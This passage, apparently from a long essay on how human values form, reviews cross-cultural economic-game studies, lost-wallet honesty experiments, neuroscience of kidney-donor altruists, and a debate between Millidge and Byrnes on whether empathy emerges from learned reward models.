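Lamalera, where crews of a dozen or more hunt whales together, scored 7 on C and 9 on M, so the formula predicts an offer of 52%. Machiguenga families, who live almost independently of one another, scored 1 and 4.5, which gives 34%. The formula ranks the two societies correctly but understates the gap between their offers. The two features together explained 68% of the variation between societies in the first analysis but only 47% in the revised one. The study covered few societies, and the researchers drew up the rankings themselves, so the results suggest but don't show that markets make people fairer.

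Many players seemed to treat the game like the sharing or gift-giving they knew from daily life. Aché hunters often leave their catch outside the camp for others to find and share out. Nearly all Aché players offered 40% or more, although nobody refused even a low offer. Hadza hunters also share meat, but some wait until dark to sneak it into their huts. Hadza players made low offers, which other Hadza players often refused. Among the Au, a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt. Some Au players offered more than half the money, and others turned such offers down.

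An offer in this game can reflect fear of refusal as well as fairness. In the dictator game, the second player must accept, so a selfish first player would give nothing. The Orma gave 31% on average, the Tsimane of Bolivia 32% and the Hadza 20%, and few people in any of these groups kept everything.

The Achuar and Quichua in the table live in the same community and often marry each other. The researcher paired them at random, so both faced the same chance of refusal, yet the Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua 25%. The size of the gap is uncertain because each group had only about 15 players. But if the gap is real, a difference in custom is much more likely to explain it than a difference in genes or in the risks they faced.

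### Punishing people who contribute

Customs also affect what happens when people try to enforce cooperation. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens and could put any number into a common project, which paid 0.4 tokens to every group member for each token invested. If all four invested everything, each ended up with 32. But if one kept all 20 while the others invested everything, that player ended up with 44 and the others with 24.

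Groups played ten rounds like this and ten in which players could also fine each other after seeing what everyone had invested. A fine cost the player who imposed it one token and took three from its target. Students everywhere fined people who had invested less than they had. In some cities, including Muscat and Athens, students also often fined people who had invested as much as they had or more.

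When fines were possible, students in Boston invested an average of 18 of their 20 tokens, while students in Athens invested 5.7. Students invested less in cities where they fined generous players more (rank correlation −0.90). Without fines, the cities differed much less, and Melbourne's students invested the least, at 4.9 tokens compared with 6.4 in Athens. Fines raised Melbourne's average to 14.1 but did not raise Athens's. The large gap between Melbourne and Athens therefore came from how people used punishment and reacted to it, not from how generous they were without it.

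Revenge probably explains some of the fines on generous players, because in most cities people imposed more of them after being fined themselves. These fines were heavier in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. One group of students can't represent a country, but the results show that the same system of penalties can support cooperation among some people and fail to do so among others of similar age and background.

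### Returning a stranger's wallet

Players in these games know that researchers are studying them. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) avoided this by handing in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant took each wallet to the counter of a bank, hotel, museum, post office or police station, said they had found it in the street, and hurried off. The wallets were transparent, and each held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

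The share of employees who emailed the owner ranged from 14% in one country to 76% in another, and differences in national wealth explained little of this. But in 38 of the 40 countries, people were more likely to report a wallet if it had money in it, and the average reporting rate rose from 40% to 51%. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the researchers also tried $94.15, the rate was 46% with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger. Most members of the public who tried to predict the American results expected people to be less likely to report a wallet with money in it, as did about half of the leading economists.

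The researchers also left the key out of some wallets in these three countries. A key is valuable to its owner but not to the finder, and employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet that had one. This suggests that some of them cared about the owner. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, so the cash may have had an effect because people don't want to see themselves as thieves.

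The ranking of countries is less reliable than the effect of money. China came last, with 7% of moneyless wallets reported, but few ordinary people there use email. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China*, handed in 660 moneyless wallets in Beijing and Shanghai with a code that let the finder reach the owner through WeChat, a popular messaging app. This time 59.3% of finders got in touch. The two experiments differed in other ways, so email may not explain the whole gap, but the original ranking probably reflected email habits as well as honesty.

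This problem doesn't affect comparisons within a country, because a finder who dislikes email dislikes it whether or not the wallet contains cash. Suspicion of scams might affect them, though. In an online experiment by Hung and colleagues, Chinese participants were more likely to suspect a scam when a wallet was empty than when it held a lot of money. Cash may therefore have made the wallets look more genuine as well as making theft feel worse. The finders were also employees at work, and some may just have been following their employer's rules.

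### Rules that most societies share

People can agree on what is right and still differ in how much they give or return. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry argues that morality everywhere is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. *Trust and Cooperation* lists the seven kinds of value this theory predicts: helping family, loyalty to the group, returning favours, bravery, respect, fairness in dividing things, and respect for property.

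Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory in 2019 on anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies. They found 962 passages that judged one of these kinds of behaviour, and 961 judged it good. The exception came from the Pacific islands of Chuuk, where people could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed he feared nobody. In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the search to 256 societies, using a computer to count words connected with each value. They found most of the seven values in most of the societies, in every region.

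A word count can show that people in a society talk about courage, but not how much they value it or whom they expect the brave to protect. The count also depends on what anthropologists chose to write down. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* argues that the theory neglects disgust, which underlies many rules about purity. Two societies could accept all seven values and still disagree about whether an official should give a job to a nephew, because one puts family before fairness and the other doesn't.

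Even if all cultures agreed on the list, that would be only partly reassuring, because values that help people cooperate can also help a group rob or kill outsiders. Group loyalty helped keep policemen shooting at Józefów, and terrorists need courage.

The strongest evidence that kindness is common across cultures comes from much smaller acts. Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023), in *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, studied video recordings of everyday life in eight cultures on five continents. They looked for moments when someone wanted immediate help, such as being passed a knife. This happened about once every two minutes, and people helped roughly seven times as often as they refused. Those who refused usually gave a reason. The cultures differed somewhat in how often people ignored a request, but little otherwise.

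These were mostly relatives and friends who would soon need help themselves, and passing a knife takes almost no effort. So the recordings don't contradict the games, in which people gave real money to someone they could not identify.

### How children come to differ

Cultures may agree about giving easy help to familiar people but differ about generosity that requires a sacrifice. To find out when such differences appear, Bailey House and colleagues compared 326 children aged 3 to 14 in six societies, including African foragers and families in Los Angeles, in a 2013 study. In one task, a child could keep two treats or take one and let another child have the other. In every society, children shared less as they approached middle childhood. After that the societies diverged, as older children became more like the adults around them. When children could share without giving up a treat, generosity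 rose steadily with age and varied little between societies.

*Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds* cites research in which children from diverse cultures start with similar tendencies to help and share, then adjust to local norms as they near adolescence. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* argues instead that young children are markedly selfish, and that children everywhere develop by meeting social norms, which differ from place to place.

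The most recent evidence supports the distinction between kindness that requires little sacrifice and kindness that requires more. In *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers*, Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) tested 336 children aged four to nine in Germany and in rural communities in Namibia, Kenya, Bolivia and Argentina. Each child watched another child play a game in which a box would not open and a container of marbles spilled. The watching child already knew how to deal with both problems. The estimated chance of helping with the box ranged only from 75% among Kikuyu children in Kenya to 88% among Quechua children in Bolivia, and it hardly changed with age.

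Help with the marbles varied more, from 45% to 76%, and fell with age in all six groups. The other child could easily pick up marbles alone, so older children seem to have learned when help is unnecessary. German children were more than three times as likely as children in any other group to both explain the box and open it, perhaps because German parents often explain things to their children. Here culture affected how children helped more than how much they helped. Zeidler and colleagues had expected the children's responses to vary more with age, but helping required little sacrifice in this task, so local norms had less room to change what children did.

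A single learning process could produce both the early similarity and the later differences. Suppose that each year a child's willingness to share, S, closes a fifth of the gap between it and the local norm, N:

S ← S + 0.2(N − S)

Two children each start out willing to give away 30% of their treats. One lives in a village where the norm is 50%, and the other in one where it is 25%. After five years the first child gives about 43% and the second about 27%. The children learn in the same way, so the whole difference comes from what their villages taught them.

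If genes fixed the same level of generosity in everyone, the societies would not diverge. Even the youngest children should differ if children simply copied whatever they saw from the beginning. Genes that differ between populations and take effect only in middle childhood could also explain the pattern, but the contrast between the Achuar and Quichua and a later experiment by House and colleagues make this less plausible.

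In that experiment, published in 2020, children in eight societies watched a video of an adult who said that either the generous or the selfish choice was the right one. Children in all eight societies became more responsive to this message with age, and the increase was similar across societies. It came in middle childhood, at about the age when children's sharing begins to match that of local adults. House and colleagues also found that adults' generosity in each society tracked what people there considered right.

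This supports shard theorists' claim that values depend heavily on the learner's path. But the process may not be as simple as they suppose, because a readiness to absorb norms in middle childhood could itself be a complex inherited ability. Following a norm in an experiment also doesn't show that a child has come to value what the norm protects.

### Whether national values are moving apart

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that countries' average answers tended to grow further apart over time on 27 of 40 survey questions. They used surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each question, they converted every country's average answer to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely the averages were spread. We might have expected values to converge, because films, trade and the internet expose people to far more of other countries'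 norms than their grandparents encountered.

Answers diverged most sharply on seven questions, which asked whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified, and whether children should learn obedience. The spread in answers about homosexuality grew by 141%. Between the first and last surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

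Often, though, countries moved in the same direction at different speeds. Between 2000 and about 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened by half.

Jackson and Medvedev found that rich Western countries account for much of the divergence. Average incomes in Hong Kong and Canada were similar throughout those two decades, so wealth alone does not explain why some countries changed faster. Neighbouring countries have also become more similar in their values, even as the differences between regions have grown.

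The newest surveys in the study suggest that the divergence is slowing. In 33 countries with data from all three decades, values were more spread out in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the spread did not change significantly in the 2010s. The divergence is mostly about how much freedom individuals should have, not whether to help people or keep promises, so it doesn't conflict with Curry's evidence that societies approve of similar kinds of cooperation.

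### The people who supposedly had no kindness

The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported an extreme exception to this agreement. From 1964 to 1967 he lived among the Ik, a small people in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda. In *The Mountain People* (1972) he called them "the loveless people" and described parents abandoning their children. He thought their culture had adapted to scarcity by becoming selfish, and he recommended rounding them up and scattering them in groups of about ten so that the culture would disappear. The book inspired a play, and the biologist Richard Dawkins cited the selfishness of the Ik as an example of how much cultures can differ.

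Turnbull had arrived shortly before a severe famine, in which several of the children and old people he knew died. The linguist Bernd Heine, who worked among the Ik in 1983, wrote that he sometimes felt he was dealing with an entirely different people from the one Turnbull described. Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, describe frequent sharing of food, water and clothing, and a saying that means "it's good to share". Many Ik also believe that spirits punish people who don't share. One man gave the more practical reason that a person who hoards grain will run out in the hungry season anyway, and then nobody will help.

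The researchers asked 120 Ik adults to play the dictator game with about a day's wages. In the plain version, people gave an average of 23% to an anonymous member of their community, compared with 35% in 17 studies of other societies. That is on the low side, but within the 19% to 52% range we would expect for another society based on those studies. When the instructions mentioned both the spirits and a recipient in need, people gave significantly more than in the plain version. The average across all versions was about 30%, close to the 28% found in a much larger collection of experiments, most of them with Western students.

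These figures are rough because each version had only 30 people, and they can't show how the Ik would have played in 1966. Turnbull may have described accurately what he saw, but he was wrong to treat the behaviour of starving people as evidence of what their culture had taught them to value. Researchers who visit a society only once can make the same mistake, including when they visit in a good year and find everyone generous.

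### Who counts as someone to help

People in very different societies approve of helping relatives, returning favours and dividing things fairly, and they readily help people they know in small ways. They differ much more in what they will give up for a stranger, whether they punish generous people, and how far they tolerate people who live unconventionally. Cultures therefore look far more alike if the standard is decency towards family and friends than if it is equal concern for everyone.

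Distance affects moral judgement as well as generosity. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues asked people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies about harmful acts such as theft. People generally condemned an act less severely if it had happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority had approved of it.

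How widely people extend moral concern also seems to vary with what they learn. Cohn and colleagues found that people returned more wallets in countries whose cultural values apply moral norms to people outside the in-group. Herrmann and colleagues found that players punished generous players more in countries where people deal mainly with close-knit groups, perhaps because they saw the other students as outsiders. Both findings are correlations between countries, so wealth or better government may explain part of them. The findings fit the evidence from wars and extremist groups, in which people kept their concern for their own side while learning to withhold it from others.

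## Studying people who are unusually altruistic

Extraordinary altruists are the rare people who make a large sacrifice or take a large risk to help a stranger, for example by donating a kidney. They show how good human values can be. Comparing them with callous people may also reveal whether a single mechanism accounts for the range from extreme indifference to extreme care. If it does, a trainer who could control that mechanism might use it both to prevent the worst outcomes and to produce the best ones.

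Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, has studied both psychopathy and extreme altruism. *The science behind psychopaths and extreme altruists* (Bhattacharjee, 2018) describes how Marsh's car skidded on a bridge when she was 19 and stopped in the fast lane, facing the traffic. A stranger ran across the highway and helped her start it again. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to take such a risk, so Marsh finds people who have already done something unusually caring or uncaring and tests how they differ from everyone else. In Big Think's *The neuroscience of extremes*, she compares this approach to memory research, where scientists often study people with amnesia or exceptional recall.

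### Responding to frightened faces

In *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014), Marsh and colleagues compared 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 20 people who had never donated an organ. Participants looked at photographs of fearful, angry and neutral faces while in a brain scanner. The donors' right amygdala responded more strongly to the fearful faces and was 8% larger on average. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic* adds that the donors were also relatively better at recognising fear. Marsh's explanation is that someone who doesn't respond to a frightened face is unlikely to feel concern for the frightened person.

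The researchers described the donors' brains as the inverse of what earlier studies had found in psychopaths. That comparison is uncertain because scans of psychopaths have given conflicting results about the amygdala. The donor study also included just 39 people, and small studies that find a difference tend to overestimate its size.

### Sharing a stranger's pain

Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz, Marsh and colleagues scanned the brains of 25 donors and 27 other people for *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress* (2018). Each participant watched a stranger receive painful pressure on a thumbnail and later received it too. Donors showed more overlap than the others between activity during their own pain and activity during the stranger's pain in the anterior insula, a region that responds to how unpleasant pain feels. The same was true of the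 fearful wait before the pain.

*Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed the experiment with a finer method. The researchers trained a program to detect from a participant's brain activity when they were in pain, then tested whether it could also detect when they were watching the stranger in pain. In several brain regions, it did this better for donors. When participants watched the stranger again after they were asked to imagine the stranger's feelings, the groups no longer differed significantly in their response to pain, although donors still responded more to the stranger's fear.

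Psychopathic offenders in the Dutch hand-video experiment responded much more like other men when researchers asked them to empathise. Such a request therefore seems to narrow the gap with ordinary people for both psychopathic and unusually altruistic people, which supports the idea that a single mechanism controls how readily people respond without being asked. The support is limited because a study of fewer than 60 people can easily miss a difference, and because the request always came in the second round, when the task was already familiar.

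However, sharing another person's pain may not be what makes people act. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* describes an experiment in which people could earn money from electric shocks to themselves or to someone else. Some people were more reluctant to profit from another person's pain than from their own, but how strongly their brains responded to the other person's pain did not predict this reluctance. In these people, a brain region that responds to rewards reacted less when the money came from hurting someone else. A child who responds this way might leave a playmate's toy alone partly because a stolen toy is less fun, and not only because the playmate's crying is unpleasant.

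### Putting a value on a stranger's welfare

Most people are more generous to a friend than to a stranger, a pattern that psychologists call social discounting. To measure it, researchers ask participants to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from the closest (1) to someone they barely know (100). Participants then make a series of choices, such as whether to keep $155 or to take $75 and let a particular person on the list have $75 as well. Anyone who takes the second option gives up $80 for that person. By varying the sums, researchers find the most that a participant will give up, v. It typically falls with social distance, N, according to the formula

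v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

Here V₀ is the amount the participant would give up if distance did not matter, and k is the rate at which generosity falls. Suppose two people both have a V₀ of $80, but k is 0.04 for one and 0.01 for the other.

| Position on the list (N) | Given up when k = 0.04 | Given up when k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $77 | $79 |
| 10 | $57 | $73 |
| 25 | $40 | $64 |
| 50 | $27 | $53 |
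| 100 | $16 | $40 |

The two people treat their closest friends almost identically. But the second would give up $40 for someone at position 100, while the first would give up that much only for someone at position 25 or closer.

In 2017 Kruti Vekaria, Marsh and colleagues compared 21 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with 39 other people. In a commentary on the study, Kalenscher (2017) notes that the donors valued a complete stranger's welfare as much as the others valued that of a good acquaintance. Yet the donors felt about as close to strangers as the others did. When participants arranged figures on a screen to show how close they felt to relatives, friends and strangers, the two groups placed them at nearly the same distances.

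Kalenscher also pointed out that the money was imaginary and that the donors presumably knew why researchers were interested in them. In *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* (2024), Amormino, Kagel and colleagues used real money, paying out a tenth of the sums in one randomly chosen decision. The 59 donors remained more generous than the 71 people in the comparison group.

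In another task, participants could give money to the person closest to them or split it between that person and someone more distant. Donors were more likely than the comparison group to split it, even though their closest friend or relative got less as a result. The donors' friends and relatives did not report significantly worse relationships with them than the comparison group's friends and relatives reported, perhaps because the donors' friends and relatives were also unusually generous to distant people.

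A flat curve doesn't always mean unusual concern for strangers. *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults* cites two studies in which autistic adults were also more generous to distant people than other adults were. The generous option never changed in those studies, so someone who liked repeating the same answer would have appeared impartial.

*Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others* (Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether donors care about strangers no more than other people do, but try harder to overcome their selfishness. The researchers scanned 77 people during the money task and found no sign that generosity took donors more effort. The groups differed instead in the amygdala and another region where activity tracked how much people valued others' welfare. The researchers also trained 25 of the non-donors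 in a meditation meant to encourage kindness. The training did not make them more generous, and they found the choices harder afterwards.

### Six kinds of altruist

Kidney donors could be unusual in ways unrelated to altruism. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared 347 altruists of six kinds with 207 other people. The rescuers had won a Carnegie medal for risking their lives to save someone. The table shows how many people of each kind took part and, for those who did the money task, what the estimates imply about k. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

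| Group | Number in study | k as a share of the comparison group's |
|---|---|---|
| Liver donors | 12 | 15% |
| Kidney donors, to a stranger | 132 | 26% |
| Humanitarian aid workers | 53 | 31% |
| Kidney donors, to a chosen person | 68 | 38% |
| Heroic rescuers | 27 | 49%* |
| Bone marrow or stem cell donors | 55 | 53%* |

Five of the six groups scored higher than the comparison group on honesty-humility, a personality trait that includes unwillingness to exploit others for gain. The sixth group, liver donors, had scores similar to the other altruists', but there were too few of them to be sure they differed from the comparison group. Four groups also reported becoming less distressed in emergencies, which may make them better able to help.

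The altruists did not consistently report more empathy than other people, which is a problem for the idea that empathy drives them. Marsh's group takes this as a sign that questionnaires measure empathy poorly, and people who score high on humility may well understate their own virtues. That explanation is plausible, but it means questionnaire results can hardly count against the theory, since a high score would support it and a low score could reflect modesty.

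### People with a damaged amygdala

If a large and active amygdala makes people generous to strangers, damage to it should make them less so. In *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025) tested five people with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a very rare genetic condition that had damaged one part of their amygdala, the basolateral amygdala, on both sides. Each decided how much money to share with eight people, from their closest friend to a stranger. They gave less overall than 16 healthy people, and their giving fell more steeply as recipients became less close to them. Most were still generous to those closest to them, but in Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*, Kalenscher mentions one woman who was ungenerous to everyone.

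This looks like the opposite of the donors' flat curve. But *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage* reports that people with the same kind of damage entrusted strangers with nearly twice as much money as healthy people did in a game where the stranger could choose how much to return. Kalenscher proposes that the basolateral amygdala helps people adapt their generosity to the situation, and that without it they fall back on simple habits, such as trusting everyone in one game and keeping the money in another. This account could explain almost any result, because it gives no way to predict which habit will take over.

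*Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient known as SM, whose amygdala is damaged on both sides. She was poor but gave her only winter coat to a freezing stranger. The paper also reports on 21 patients with amygdala damage on one side. For each of 40 photographs of children, participants chose to describe the child's appearance or focus on the child's feelings. The patients with one-sided damage chose feelings 43% of the time, compared with 39% for patients with damage elsewhere and 52% for healthy people, and the differences were not significant. However, choosing to focus on a child's feelings requires no sacrifice, and these 21 patients still had one undamaged amygdala.

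The amygdala probably affects how far generosity extends, but SM's case shows that a person can be extremely kind without an intact one. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a review of 32 brain-scanning studies, finds that altruism involves a network of regions. So if a single mechanism explains the whole range from callousness to extreme care, it is unlikely to be the size or activity of the amygdala alone.

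### Marsh's argument from psychopathy

Marsh uses the existence of callous people to argue that human beings are not fundamentally selfish. If they were, she reasons, everyone would be like psychopaths, and psychopathy would not stand out as a disorder. She estimates that 1% or 2% of people have extreme psychopathy, and places everyone on a "caring continuum" with most people in the middle and extraordinary altruists at the far end.

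The argument shows that most people have something psychopathic people lack, but it doesn't show that this is concern for others. If everybody were selfish but most people dreaded shame and punishment, the few who didn't would lie and cheat more than the rest. Psychologists would classify those few as a distinct group, even though nobody in the population cared about others. Marsh herself describes psychopathic people as bold and impulsive as well as callous, so callousness is not the only difference.

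Kidney donors are better evidence against the view that everyone is selfish. Nobody expects people to give a kidney to a stranger, and Kalenscher notes that others sometimes frown on it, so fear of disapproval is a poor explanation for donating. But donors are so unusual that studying them reveals little about most people. The dictator games in the previous section are more useful for that. Few players kept all the money, which suggests that most people care somewhat about a stranger, or at least about treating one fairly, but not that they care very much.

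### Studying altruists after they have helped

The people in these studies had chosen to help, and most had then chosen to take part in research. Hospitals had also screened the organ donors. Screening could explain why kidney donors stay calm in emergencies, but not why heroic rescuers do, since nobody screened them. Rhoads and colleagues argue that generous people are more likely to volunteer for research, so the comparison groups were probably kinder than average, and the true differences may be larger than those measured.

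It is harder to rule out that helping changed the altruists. Someone who gives away a kidney may conclude that they are generous and answer researchers' questions accordingly. To test altruists before they helped anyone in this way, researchers would have to start with hundreds of thousands or even millions of people and follow them for ten years or more until a few did something extraordinary.

Rhoads and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that altruists were just living up to a new self-image. Altruists usually insist that they are ordinary and that anyone in their position would have done the same. And when the researchers asked 409 other Americans what altruists are like, the respondents expected altruists to score above average on five of six personality traits, including being more outgoing and conscientious. The real altruists stood out reliably on only one. This is good evidence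 that they were not acting out a stereotype. It is weaker evidence against a real change, since a donor who spends months thinking about a sick stranger might come to care more about strangers.

### Upbringing and principle

Samuel Oliner survived the Holocaust as a boy in Poland with the help of a Christian woman. In *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), he and Pearl Oliner drew on interviews with 406 people who had rescued Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe and 126 who had not. Rescuers more often remembered close families, parents who explained what they had done wrong instead of hitting them, and lessons about duties to all people, not just their own group.

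Only about a tenth of the rescuers acted mainly on a moral principle they had worked out for themselves. More than a third were moved mainly by the victims' suffering, and about half by the expectations of a group they respected, such as a church or a resistance network. So loyalty to a group, which helped keep policemen shooting at Józefów, led other people to hide Jews.

These interviews took place decades after the war, and the rescuers may have remembered their parents as better than they were. Kind parents also pass on their genes, so the interviews can't show how much of the rescuers' altruism came from their upbringing. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the interviews in 2000 and found that people were much more likely to help if somebody had asked them to. Some of those who did nothing may have had the same values as the rescuers but never been asked.

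Reasoning seems more important for people who help those they will never meet. *Who gives?* (2023) studied people who had signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income to charity. According to The NonProfit Times' *Revenue And Characteristics Of Donors With Empathy*, these donors enjoyed thinking more than other people, were more open-minded and extended moral concern more widely. But like the kidney donors, they were also better at recognising fearful faces. Sensitivity to distress and careful reasoning may therefore work together, with reasoning directing concern towards people the donor never sees.

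Some children extend their concern to animals without following their parents. Wilks, Sacchi and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, surveyed 111 adults who had become vegetarian before the age of ten in families that ate meat. These adults described themselves as more compassionate than 177 people who had grown up eating meat did, but did not differ significantly from 97 who had grown up vegetarian with at least one relative. They were no better at recognising fear, but nearly everyone got almost all the faces right, so the test was very unlikely to show a difference. The results suggest that children can reach the same concern for animals by their own decision or through their family. However, most of the differences between vegetarians and meat-eaters did not appear in children aged 8 to 11, so some may have developed after years of not eating meat.

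Altruists' stated principles are a poor predictor of how much they will do for others. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) found that 61 kidney donors agreed more strongly with the ideal of helping everyone impartially than 58 other people did. But in the later study with real money, donors who agreed more strongly did not divide the money more evenly. Perhaps too few donors disagreed with the ideal for a difference to show.

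### Rare acts and rare values

In 2017, 258 Americans gave a kidney to a stranger, or about one adult in a million. At that rate, roughly one in 17,000 would do so over 60 years of adult life. About one person in a million has signed the pledge to give away a tenth of their income (9,137 of eight billion people), but many religious people give that much without signing it.

An act can be far rarer than the values behind it. British law did not allow people to donate a kidney to a stranger until 2006, and more than 1,000 had done so by 2022. Britons did not suddenly become kinder when the law changed. Suppose that one adult in 20 cares enough to donate, that one in 500 of those seriously considers it in a given year, and that one in 100 of those passes the medical tests and goes through with it. Then one adult in a million donates each year. The rate would be the same if only one adult in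 2,000 cared enough but those people were a hundred times as likely to act. We can't tell from donation figures alone which of these is closer to the truth.

The personality results suggest that altruists' values are much more common than acts such as donating a kidney. Rhoads and colleagues estimate that each extra point of honesty-humility, on a five-point scale, multiplies the odds of being an altruist by 1.84. That would raise the yearly chance of donating a kidney from one in a million to about two in a million, so almost no one with a donor's personality donates.

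Measurements of generosity support the same conclusion. Amormino and colleagues estimate that kidney donors were 0.8 standard deviations more generous than other people in the 2017 money task. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, about one ordinary person in five is at least as generous to distant people as the average donor. This does not mean that a fifth of the population would donate a kidney if asked, since giving up imaginary money is much easier. But picking someone that generous would take just over two halvings of the population, compared with the ten needed to find the most caring of 1,024 people.

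## Judging whether concern for others needs innate circuitry

Kidney donors and psychopaths differ greatly in how much they care about strangers, but comparing them doesn't explain why ordinary people care at all. If rewards shape values, such concern is puzzling, because you don't feel the pain of someone else's burn or get full from their meal. Perhaps the brain has an inborn reward that responds to other people's feelings, or perhaps ordinary learning can produce concern without one.

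### Empathy as a by-product of learning

Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that ordinary learning is enough to produce empathy. The brain builds a very detailed model of the world but has only a few simple inborn rewards. Nobody can experience every situation, so the brain learns to predict the reward of a new situation from its resemblance to familiar ones. This is how you know that falling off a roof would hurt, even if you have never done it.

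Suppose a girl who once burnt her hand on a stove sees her brother do the same. Her brain uses many of the same concepts for both events, including stove, hand and pain. Millidge points out that keeping separate concepts for herself and for everybody else would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience. Because her representations of the two burns overlap, her reward predictor rates her brother's burn as bad too, and she winces and wants to help him. On this view, empathy begins as a mistake, because a predictor trained on her own pain generalises to his.

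If Millidge is right, people should empathise most with those who resemble them, and empathy should be widespread among mammals and birds, whose brains learn in much the same way. Both seem to be true, but they are weak support because natural selection for helping relatives and allies could produce the same patterns. The account also explains how a mind can understand others without caring about them. Any good model of the world will include other people's thoughts, since these help predict what people will do, but a mind could model someone's distress perfectly without feeling anything in response.

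### Why the mistake should not last

Steven Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that a learner would soon correct this mistake. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may expect to love feta. She finds out with the first bite whether she does, and no adult likes feta because they like tofu. Similarly, eating tofu yourself resembles watching your friend Ahmed eat it, but only eating it yourself fills your stomach. A baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, until she learns that this doesn't get her a hug.

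The update rule from the toy-grabbing example, V ← V + α(r − V), shows how quickly the correction could happen. Let V be how bad the girl expects her brother's pain to be for her. Suppose her own burn was worth −10 and 60% of this spills over to his pain, so V starts at −6. Her hand is unhurt when he burns his, so r is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, V halves each time she sees him hurt. The table compares this with two ways the brain might preserve her concern.

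| Times she has seen him hurt | Ordinary learning (r = 0) | Learning switched off (α = 0) | Inborn punishment (r = −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.00 | −6.00 | −6.00 |
| 1 | −3.00 | −6.00 | −5.00 |
| 2 | −1.50 | −6.00 | −4.50 |
| 3 | −0.75 | −6.00 | −4.25 |
| 4 | −0.38 | −6.00 | −4.13 |
| 5 | −0.19 | −6.00 | −4.06 |

This correction need not make the girl careless about her own hand, even though both events involve the same concept of pain. Suppose the predictor adds one number for pain and another for whose pain it is. If pain contributes −4, "mine" −6 and "his" +4, her own burn totals −10 and his totals 0. A brain can therefore use the same concept for its own pain and other people's, as Byrnes thinks it does, without being motivated by other people's pain.

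Byrnes had earlier raised the same objection in the discussion below Millidge's essay, using chocolate as the example. Millidge replied that people do lose a good deal of empathy with age and experience, as the correction would predict. Millidge also said that where empathy survives, the brain may issue a real reward or punishment when it detects another person's feelings, depending on whether that person is a friend or an enemy.

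The second answer would preserve empathy, as in the last column of the table, but accepting it means giving up much of the claim that empathy arises by default. The spillover would be only a starting point, and some other factor would determine whether it lasts. Millidge left open whether that factor is learned or innate. If it is innate, the two authors agree on the main point.

Some reactions outlast childhood without any obvious reward. For example, many adults cringe when they see someone punched in the stomach. Byrnes explains that cringing takes little effort. If a sudden movement has a 2% chance of coming before a blow, it is worth tensing your stomach 50 times to protect yourself once, so the brain gains little by correcting the false alarms. This can't explain why people risk their lives or submit to torture for others, since few mistakes could harm them more.

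Another participant suggested that r may not be zero, because being kind usually benefits the person who does it. A child whose parents are content is more likely to get fed, and an adult who treats people well usually gets treated well in return. Byrnes objected that people drop other childhood habits as soon as their circumstances change. Children learn that they mustn't drive, for instance, but start driving without a qualm once they are old enough. The participant replied that kindness, unlike not driving, remains beneficial in nearly every environment. The argument may explain a lot of everyday courtesy, but it explains poorly why someone would give a kidney to a stranger.

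### A circuit that responds to other people's feelings

Byrnes's own theory appears in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). It has to address the problem Turner raised about genes, because no inborn circuit can be wired in advance to detect the pattern of brain activity that will come to mean "Zoe is upset". Byrnes proposes that the circuit detects only the feeling, which an inborn circuit can do, and that timing determines whose feeling it is.

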